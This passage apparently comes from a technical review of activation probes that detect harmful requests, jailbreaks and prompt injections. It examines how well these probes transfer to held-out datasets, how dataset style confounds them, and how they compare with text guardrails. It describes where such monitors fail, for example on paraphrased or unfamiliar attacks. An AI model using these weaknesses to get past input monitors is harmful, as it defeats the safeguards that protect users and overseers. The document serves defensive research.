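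Fomin's audit for duplicates found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset. When a developer holds out one dataset, any copies of its prompts in other datasets stay in the training data, so leaving datasets out does not eliminate this leakage, although Fomin writes that it does. The false positive rates on Fomin's benign datasets may therefore be a little too low.

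The third step is easy to get wrong. In facial-expression research, *Beyond the Fold* (2026) states it strictly, letting no people, video frames, summary statistics or validation scores from the held-out dataset influence training or tuning. Fomin, comparing language models, instead picked each model's layer and token position by accuracy on the held-out datasets. This makes the results somewhat too favourable, since average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on that choice. A stricter developer would choose the layer by repeating the whole procedure within the remaining datasets.

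A random validation split is little help in choosing a layer. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports validation scores near 1.0 at most layers, so its probes use the near-best layer closest to the middle of the model.

AUC needs both classes, so it can't be computed on a dataset with only one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, therefore rank each held-out dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. But each round of holding out data trains a different probe, and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives malicious prompts a score of 3 and benign ones 1, while another gives them 0 and −2. Each probe has an AUC of 1, but pooling their scores lowers the AUC to 0.75 because the second probe's malicious prompts score below the first probe's benign ones. David and Fomin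 therefore trust differences between versions of a probe more than the absolute figures.

### The gap in Fomin's study

Fomin trained logistic regression on the activation at the end of the user's message. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret, and injections hidden in emails, code, tables and tool outputs. Malicious prompts make up 47% of the total.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out | Reported gap in points |
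|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last row's AUCs differ by 16.9 points, so one of its three figures is probably slightly off.) The four models scored almost the same in cross-validation. A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B gave an AUC of 0.910 with datasets held out, no higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

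The held-out AUCs pool scores from 17 probes, so mismatched scales could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. *Latent Undertow* used the same protocol on 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, and computed AUC separately within each of the seven datasets that contain both classes. Its best probe averaged 0.918, compared with 0.998 in cross-validation.

The gap also appears on datasets that contain both classes. Half of the jayavibhav dataset is malicious, and accuracy on it was 94.5% on the official test split but 69.1% when Fomin held the whole dataset out of training. On qualifire, which is 40% malicious, accuracy was 95.8% on the test split and 77.8% when the dataset was held out. On safeguard, however, the difference was only 1.2 points.

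Results for individual datasets vary far more than the averages suggest. The table gives accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B at the default threshold. Accuracy equals recall when a dataset is all malicious and one minus the false positive rate when it is all benign.

| Held-out dataset | Malicious | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 100% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 100% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
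| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 91% | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 100% | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| BIPIA (injections in email, code and tables) | 95% | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool outputs) | 100% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| llmail (injections in email) | 100% | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 50% | 69.1% | 76.6% |
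| qualifire (mixed attacks) | 40% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| deepset (mixed attacks) | 37% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| safeguard (mixed attacks) | 30% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Enron (email) | 0% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| 10k_prompts (varied prompts) | 0% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| softAge (prompt engineering) | 0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron's ordinary business emails but only 0.4% of the examples in Dolly. In *Latent Undertow*, accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about one point across cross-validation folds.

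A good result on one model doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The InjecAgent probe caught 98.9% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Recall also depends on which layer and token the probe reads. On Llama-3.3-70B, it was 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at the final layer. Reading the last formatting token instead of the end of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on llmail from 71.4% to 29.1%.

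Some of these swings could come from misplaced thresholds, because they were all measured at one fixed cut-off. David and Fomin's figures suggest that probes are often weak at ranking malicious prompts above benign ones too. Their plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.80 on deepset. With thresholds that flagged 1% of benign prompts, it caught 24.2% of the malicious prompts on HarmBench and 5.9% on deepset.

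### Comparisons under the stricter test

Holding datasets out can change which type of probe looks best. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled AUC was 0.912 for raw activations, 0.838 for SAE features, and 0.841 for a small neural network on the raw activations. Average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was 81.8% for raw activations and 74.5% for SAE features. Much of that difference comes from BIPIA, the largest dataset. Without it, the averages would be about 85.0% and 82.5%. SAE features did better than raw activations on nine of the 17 datasets.

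On Gemma-3-27B the order was reversed, with 76.2% accuracy for SAE features and 68.3% for raw activations. This comparison uses a fixed threshold, so it may partly reflect where each probe's scores fell relative to the threshold. Either way, a developer cannot assume that the feature type that works better on one model will work better on another.

Fomin also compared the probe with three text-based guardrails: PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta; Llama Guard 3; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, asked to judge each prompt. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on the benign datasets matched the guardrail's.

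| Detector (false positive rate) | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (0.4%) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe (0.4%) | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (3.0%) | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe (3.0%) | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge (4.4%) | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe (4.4%) | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

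The probe's advantage on indirect injections holds only at the two settings that allow more false positives. Fomin claims in the summary that the advantage holds against all three guardrails, but at a false positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 caught more indirect injections and jailbreaks than the probe, and it caught every extraction attempt. The probe had a clearer advantage on InjecAgent, catching 94.5% at the 4.4% false positive setting, compared with 21.5% for the judge. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3 were not tested on InjecAgent because they cannot represent tool definitions.

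The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. On a smaller set of indirect injections and benign prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of the injections across four versions of its instructions, with false positive rates between 0.5% and 18.9%. The best version with a tolerable false positive rate (3.5%) caught 46.0% of the injections, while the probe caught 68.2%.

These comparisons may favor the guardrails, because Fomin retrained the probe without each test dataset but used the guardrails as released. If a guardrail's developers trained it on some of the same public data, its scores are too high. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta dealt with a similar problem by testing PromptGuard on data that were new to it. Meta published no competitors' scores on that set, because it had selected the data with only PromptGuard in mind.

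### Coefficient retention

To find the features that make a probe dependent on particular datasets, Fomin fits the probe once on everything and then again without each dataset in turn. The coefficient retention of feature j is

r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j^(−i) / w_j

where w_j is the feature's weight in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.76 without the first dataset, 0.04 without the second and 0.72 without the third. The ratios are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.90, so the retention is 0.05, and nearly all of the weight depended on the second dataset. A negative ratio means that the weight changed sign.

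Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a developer who looked only at how often each feature was active would have mistaken them for good attack features. One of the six kept 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was held out of training.

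Retention is most useful for choosing which features to inspect, because it doesn't reliably identify shortcuts. A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognises them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between correlated features without much effect on the score. A shortcut can also have high retention, because a feature that detects a house style shared by two malicious datasets will keep its weight when either one is left out.

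Fomin also multiplies each feature's contribution to a score by the feature's retention, to better explain why the probe flagged a prompt. This changed the 20 top-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved up had much higher retention than those that moved down, but the formula almost guarantees that. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

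Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts to see whether results on held-out datasets would improve, as they should if the shortcuts caused the gap. The average AUC on datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features carry the same information. This seems plausible, since the SAE has 131,072 features and the analysis covers 50 of them.

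### Dataset identity and the seven repairs

A broader repair removes dataset-identifying information from the activations. Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets. Of the harm probe's weight vector, 9.2% lay within these directions, compared with 0.4% for 16 random ones. Removing the 16 dataset-distinguishing directions reduced average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random ones had almost no effect. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising 21.4 points on llmail and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent.

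So the directions that identify datasets partially overlap with those that detect harm. Some overlap is unavoidable because most datasets in this benchmark contain a single class. Even a perfect harm detector would therefore reveal something about which dataset a prompt came from, and erasing dataset identity would erase part of the harm signal. The measurements cannot distinguish this effect from a deeper connection inside the model.

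None of the seven standard repairs that Fomin tried made much difference overall.

| Repair | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the features to defeat a second classifier that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
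| Weighting attack categories equally | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting the 22 Gemma shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap, but the comparison is loose because the changes appear to be in accuracy, while the gap is in AUC. The changes are small either way. Some of the tests were also weak. The original probe already balanced the two classes, so balancing them again could hardly help. The first repair raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin found no settings that were both better on average and stable between runs, but did not search exhaustively.

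### Holding out attack families, applications and months

Holding out one dataset can still leave a very similar one in the training data. When Fomin held out whole categories instead, recall on harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the classifier could no longer train on AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about a percentage point. A developer who expects new kinds of attack should therefore hold out categories as well as datasets.

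Tests that hold out attacks but keep the same benign source can be too easy. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from four families, each held out of training in turn, with no false positives. But the benign prompts were split at random, so the detector had already seen prompts from the same source. *BASIS* (2026) trained a probe on each of six injection types and tested each probe on all six. The AUC was 1.000 for every pair, but all the tests were within one benchmark. These detectors may well generalise, but they could also have got the same scores by learning what the benchmark's benign prompts look like.

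Some detectors do transfer almost perfectly to new benign data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained its detector of trigger-based injections with Enron emails as the only benign text, and the detector still had AUCs of at least 0.9996 on 100-word extracts from other collections. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a detector that uses attention patterns, had error rates close to zero on an outside benchmark. Both detect only prompt injections, whereas Fomin's single direction has to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and extraction attempts too.

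Results for jailbreaks are much closer to Fomin's. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four models and tested them on twelve jailbreak families absent from training. Average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95. With thresholds set to flag 1% of real users' benign prompts, the probes caught 19% to 42% of attacks. On all four models they missed every attack from one family, although the AUC for that family was 0.97 on one model.

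For a product that uses tools, a whole application can be held out instead of a dataset. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* trains on two of four applications, such as banking and Slack, and tests on the other two, so the test covers new tools, data and tasks. Even within familiar applications, the standard probe's median AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the benign examples were clean copies of the attacked conversations. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly makes its test on outside data harder by adding benign prompts that contain typical attack wording.

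Another option is to train on earlier data and test on later data. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a text classifier on the first month, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This is a much smaller loss than in most tests on held-out datasets. One likely reason is that they sampled many of the jailbreaks in proportion to their popularity on a public website, so later months probably repeat many early ones.

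These tests depend on which datasets the developer has collected. As Fomin points out, the results will be too optimistic if the datasets share construction methods, and they can err in either direction if the datasets differ from real traffic. The tests also measure only static shift, and Fomin cites work from 2025 in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve published defences.

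A defender can also watch for attacks that resemble none of the collected sources. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare the activations of successive attack prompts with each known source and raise an alarm only when the recent prompts fit no single source. A monitor that used only the last 12 prompts detected 46% of the sources left out of the comparison set, and one that used the whole history detected 65%.

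## Testing whether the classifier reads meaning or wording

Leave-one-dataset-out validation measures how much worse a probe does on a new source, but it can't show what the probe was responding to. A developer can learn more by changing a prompt's meaning while keeping its wording fixed, or the reverse, and by checking how well word counts alone can classify the prompts. Wang and colleagues applied four such tests to the probes that had low recall on HarmBench and AdvBench.

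| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | What a detector of harm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count baseline | The prompts and their labels | The classifier gets word counts instead of activations | Clearly beat the word counts |
| Harmless substitution | Sentence form and length | Harmful content becomes benign | Stop flagging the prompt |
| Paraphrase | Content | Phrasing and sentence form | Give the same verdict |
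| Alarming vocabulary | Alarming words | The request becomes harmless | Leave the prompt unflagged |

All of these probes were over 98% accurate on held-out parts of their training datasets. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's recall fell further, from 29.0% to 7.5% on HarmBench and from 41.7% to 15.2% on AdvBench, when ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set.

### Word counts

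Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that uses only the words of a prompt. Its score is

log(P(harmful) / P(benign)) + Σ n_v · log(P(v | harmful) / P(v | benign))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, n_v is the number of times word v occurs in the prompt, and P(v | harmful) is that word's share of all the words in the harmful training prompts. A word that makes up 0.4% of the harmful text and 0.1% of the benign text adds log 4, or about 1.4, each time it occurs. Word order makes no difference unless the developer also counts pairs or triples of adjacent words, which Wang and colleagues did in some versions.

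Naive Bayes, trained and tested on the same splits as the probes, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets. A classifier can therefore separate the datasets without understanding the requests. The probes may separate them differently, though, because two classifiers can agree on every prompt for different reasons.

Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes results only on familiar datasets, though results on new ones would be more informative. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares a word-based classifier with a probe on datasets from outside the training data, but for a different label, whether a conversation involves high stakes. The word-based classifier did far worse. The synthetic training set was deliberately varied in language, length, tone and prompt style, which may have helped the probe.

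Word counts can do well at detecting adversarial content on standard test sets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts, and got AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. On sentiment, where individual words can mislead because "not bad" is praise, TF-IDF reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on activations. A high AUC on toxicity or jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a probe responds to meaning.

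A classifier can separate some datasets without using words. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca instruction did, so a classifier that checked only for a final mark had an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the marks before fitting any probe. For prompt injections, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test from only text lengths and position in the conversation. A baseline should therefore include length, punctuation and position as well as words.

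Wang and colleagues' comparison of layers also suggests that their training datasets were easy to tell apart. A probe on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has combined little information across tokens, was 97.9% accurate in distribution. The probe used the last token, so much of that accuracy may come from how the prompts end.

### Harmless content in a harmful prompt's form

For the substitution test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each harmful prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is benign, so accuracy is the share of them the probe classifies as benign.

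The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca let through 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the probes let through between 8% and 37% of the cleaned prompts. On Gemma-3-4B, a small neural network did about as badly as the linear classifiers.

The procedure may exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example in their instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some cleaned prompts are probably nonsense. They report no human check of the results. Their percentages for HarmBench are also consistent with a test on all 200 cleaned prompts rather than on a held-out fifth. If they tested on all 200, the probe had trained on the harmful originals of most of them, and a probe with thousands of weights may partly recognise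 near-copies of its training prompts. Even so, it is hard to see how a probe that relied much more on content than on form could flag four in five of the cleaned prompts.

### Paraphrase

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned AdvBench prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. The Llama probe classified 96.0% of the paraphrased prompts as harmless, the Gemma-3-4B probe 82.7%, and the Qwen2.5-14B probe 99.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of harmful instructions.

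However, they paraphrased only harmless prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that the Llama probe flagged.

| | AdvBench phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | about 99% | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% | 4.0% |

(The top-left figure is approximate because the original test mixed both classes.)

A probe that flagged most paraphrased harmful prompts would be responding to content as well as form, while a rate of about 4% would mean it was responding almost entirely to form. A probe that labels anything unfamiliar as benign would also let through nearly all harmless paraphrases. GPT-4o's phrasing may even resemble the benign class, since a language model also wrote Alpaca's instructions.

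The low recall on HarmBench suggests that the missing figure would be low, as does Karne's experiment, in which softer wording of harmful requests lowered their harmfulness scores. But HarmBench differs from AdvBench in more than phrasing, and Karne used a different model and a different direction. Wang and colleagues could have measured the figure just by running their paraphrasing instructions on the original AdvBench prompts.

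### Alarming words in harmless prompts

The last of the four tests uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, standard probes for prompt injection similarly flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection.

On XSTest, the probes often raise false alarms on safe prompts that contain alarming words, but this doesn't show that the words are the cause. "How can I kill a Python process?" also has the form of many harmful questions, and a probe that had learned to flag "How can I" would make the same mistake. Removing the alarming word from each safe prompt and scoring it again would help separate the two explanations. The probes may have scored XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts even higher, but Wang and colleagues don't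 report those scores.

### A misplaced threshold, a lost ranking or a confounded training set

Accuracy on an all-harmful set like HarmBench is recall at one threshold. Low accuracy could mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above safe ones, or only that every score has fallen, as in the earlier shifted-score example. The false positive rate on XSTest's safe prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

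If a probe ranks harmful prompts well above benign ones, its recall should exceed its false positive rate at any threshold. But in nine of Wang and colleagues' 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's benign instructions. For example, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. These nine probes failed to rank harmful prompts above benign ones, at least among the highest scores, and a shift that lowered every score equally could not have caused that failure.

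Llorente-Saguer got a much better ranking from similar training data. In 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, a direction fitted to 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca instructions ranked HarmBench prompts above XSTest's safe prompts with an average AUC of 0.979. The average AUC for JailbreakBench was 0.975. If Wang and colleagues' probes ranked these prompts equally well, a misplaced threshold could explain the probes' false alarms on XSTest.

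The two studies differ in their models, the layer they used and whether they removed final punctuation, among other things. Llorente-Saguer also took the largest value of each activation entry across all the tokens in the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues used the last token. The high AUCs could still reflect the form of the prompts rather than their meaning, because HarmBench consists mostly of commands and XSTest mostly of questions. Ranking XSTest's own unsafe prompts against its safe ones would have avoided this problem.

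Even when a probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, the activations may still contain the information needed to separate them. In Wang and colleagues' training data, each class of content always appeared in its own dataset's phrasing. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for phrasing and the second for content, both measured from the midpoint between the classes. Harmful training prompts are at (2, 1) and benign ones at (−2, −1), so the difference in means points along (2, 1).

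| Prompt | Activation | Score with w = (2, 1) | Score with w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar phrasing | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Benign, familiar phrasing | (−2, −1) | −5 | −1 |
| Cleaned prompt | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| Harmful, new phrasing | (−2, 1) | −3 | 1 |

With a threshold of zero, the direction (2, 1) classifies the training data perfectly, but it flags the cleaned prompt and misses the harmful prompt in new phrasing. Wang and colleagues found this pattern. Yet the second entry records content without error, so the direction (0, 1) classifies all four prompts correctly. The training set can't show which direction is better because it contains neither of the mixed combinations.

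Wang and colleagues' results therefore point more directly to a problem with the training set than to one with the model's activations. Wang and colleagues also blame the probing method, arguing that it inherently learns superficial patterns because different classifiers failed in the same way. But all of those classifiers were trained on data with the same confounding, which could also explain the shared failure.

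Wang and colleagues find that the models can do better than the probes. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. That may be true, but harmful words are common in AdvBench and HarmBench and rare in Alpaca and Dolly, so a good keyword list might also do well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts and the XSTest prompts would be a harder test.

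Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation, and the cleaned prompts lay close to the harmful originals. The two groups could still be linearly separable, because such a plot can leave out the direction that separates them if content changes the activations less than phrasing does.

### An AUC far below one half

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to Wang and colleagues', using AUC instead of accuracy. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUC of linear probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes rely on surface features of the text rather than on intent. Standard probes also had weaknesses on pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary. In a pilot study, training on such pairs helped.

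A sharp drop in AUC shows that the deleted words mattered, but if AUC falls below 0.10, the probe's scores still contain a lot of information about the class. Scores unrelated to the label would give an AUC near 0.5. At an AUC of 0.10, a random malicious prompt scores lower than a random benign one 90% of the time, so reversing the sign of every score would give an AUC of 0.90. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 20 prompts in each class, 0.10 is more than four standard errors below 0.5.

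Suppose a probe only counts alarming words, and each malicious prompt contains three and each benign prompt one. Deleting these words from only the malicious prompts lowers their count to zero, below the benign count of one, so AUC falls from 1 to 0. Deleting them from both classes makes every count zero, so AUC is 0.5. Such a probe can therefore rank the classes in reverse, but only if the editing treats them differently.

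The ranking could also reverse because the probe gives a negative weight to another feature that is more common in malicious prompts. The alarming words would outweigh that feature in the original prompts, but deleting them would leave only its negative effect on the score. A useful control would delete the same list of words from both classes and, in a separate run, the same number of random words. If random deletions also reversed the ranking, damage to the text would be a better explanation than the loss of particular words.

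A developer can't repair the probe by reversing its scores, since that would turn the AUC of 1.0 on unedited prompts into 0. The reversed ranking of the edited prompts is evidence that the probe depended heavily on the deleted words, and also that its direction still separates the edited prompts by class. The drop in AUC alone isn't enough to explain why it still separates them.

### Probes that beat the words, by a margin that varies

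Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest, where alarming words are much less informative because they occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. Tsatsos held out whole groups, each containing a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, so the alarming words in those groups appeared only at test time. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups.

The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. A classifier using single words had an AUC of 0.679, and one using prompt length had 0.508, close to chance. The probes on the four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931, and each beat the best text-only classifier in all eight held-out groups. This is good evidence that linear probes can use more than word counts when word counts alone are not enough to classify the training data.

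On OR-Bench, which other people built by a different method, the probes kept much less of their lead.

| Base model | Probe's lead on XSTest (AUC) | Probe's lead on OR-Bench (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The text classifier's AUC on OR-Bench was 0.640, and for Llama-3.1-8B its error margin overlaps with the probe's. The probes also raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard negatives. Tsatsos concludes from these results that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, and describes the finding as a partial reproduction of Wang and colleagues' negative result. Some of the false alarms may only reflect errors in OR-Bench's automated labels.

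The lead over the word-count classifier also overstates how much the probes respond to intent, because that classifier had at most 450 labelled prompts to learn from, while the language model had already learned which words have related meanings. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, increasing the number of labels from 500 to about 5,000 raised the AUC of a TF-IDF toxicity classifier from 0.836 to 0.904.

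XSTest's pairs also differ in some of their words. "Kill a person" and "kill a Python process" use the same verb with different objects, so a classifier that could recognize nouns for people could often tell such pairs apart without considering the whole request. A stronger baseline would train a linear classifier on the average of each request's word vectors, which represent the meanings of single words. If a probe beat that baseline too, word meanings alone could not easily explain its advantage.

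Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works when its model is replaced. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version and to a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on text written by a stronger reasoning model. The difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

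Geometry explains part of this. If each class forms a round cloud of activations, rotating the difference in means by an angle θ away from the probe's direction multiplies the separation d′ by cos θ. With a d′ of 2, a rotation of 30 degrees leaves 1.73, and AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

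Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the harm direction. A stable AUC across models therefore shows that the probe's signal survived retraining, but not whether that signal represents intent or wording, since a probe for alarming words could survive just as well.

Larger rotations can sharply reduce recall at a low false positive rate even when AUC stays high. In three model families, Llorente-Saguer also found small losses when moving a direction from a base model to its chat version. In Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees. The old direction still had an AUC of 0.922 on the chat model, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat model.

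The threshold is less stable than the ranking even when the rotation is small. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although AUC hardly changed. Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets in the earlier comparison of XSTest and OR-Bench, so a developer has to reset the threshold for each new model and dataset.

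### Matched pairs that differ only in intent

A fair test of whether a probe responds to meaning would use pairs of prompts that share both vocabulary and form and differ only in what the person wants. Here is one such pair:

- How can I find out whether my ex is secretly tracking my phone?
- How can I secretly track my ex's phone without my ex finding out?

Both questions begin with "How can I", are similar in length, and share almost all of their important words. A word-count classifier should therefore get an AUC near 0.5 on a set of such pairs, and the developer should check that it does before testing the probe. If word counts separate the classes, the pairs are not matched well enough.

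*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) used a similar design with 450 manually reviewed pairs. It trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on the pairs without retraining. In some cases, probes that ranked the original data well were much worse at ranking the matched prompts, and errors remained on held-out pairs after the threshold was reset. A misplaced threshold therefore can't fully explain those cases.

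The paper also found that a harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner even though the two classes overlap across pairs. Suppose three pairs have these scores:

| Pair | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in every pair, but AUC over all nine combinations of a harmful and a harmless request is only 6/9, or 0.67. A threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the three harmless ones. This could happen if the score depends on intent but depends more on topic. Within-pair accuracy shows whether the probe responds to intent at all, while AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate show whether it could work as a filter. A fair test should report all three.

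The test pairs should also use phrasings that were not in the probe's training data. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) does this for a harmless kind of intent, whether someone sharing news wants it celebrated or evaluated. It trained a probe on seven of eight pairs of phrasings, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this until each pair had been held out. A word-count classifier went through the same procedure. The probe scored well above both the word-count classifier and a baseline with shuffled labels. In an early version, only one of the two classes contained an explicit instruction, which the probe could have detected instead of the intent, so the paper added a version with an instruction in both. The study used 120 examples and one small model, so it is more useful as a template than as evidence about detecting harm.

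A full test would also include the combination of content and phrasing missing from Wang and colleagues' paraphrase experiment. For each request, the developer would write a harmful and a harmless version and put each into both familiar and unfamiliar phrasing. The effect of content is the difference in score between the harmful and harmless versions in the same phrasing, and the effect of phrasing is the difference between the two phrasings of the same content. People who don't know the probe's scores should check every label, because an automatic rewrite can remove some or all of the harm. If the probe fails, the developer can train a second probe on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Success would show that the activations contain a usable linear signal that the first probe did not learn to use from the original training set, whereas failure would suggest a problem with the activations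 or the limits of a linear classifier.

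## Changing the training data or the features to improve transfer

When a probe fails on new data, a developer can change its training examples, limit the features it can use, or refit it on recent prompts. The table lists the main options, roughly ordered from those that work with public data to those that need labelled examples from deployment.

| Change | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| More varied data | Labelled prompts from additional sources |
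| Matched hard negatives | Benign prompts that share an attack's wording, format or position |
| Style rewrites | A way to reword prompts without changing their labels |
| Group reweighting | A style or source label for every training prompt |
| Restriction to a subspace | A way to choose the subspace |
| Refitting | Recent examples, usually with labels |

### More varied data

Adding training sources improves transfer if it makes style vary within both classes. Most of the datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* contain only one class, so even a probe trained on 16 of the 17 can still associate some datasets' styles with one label.

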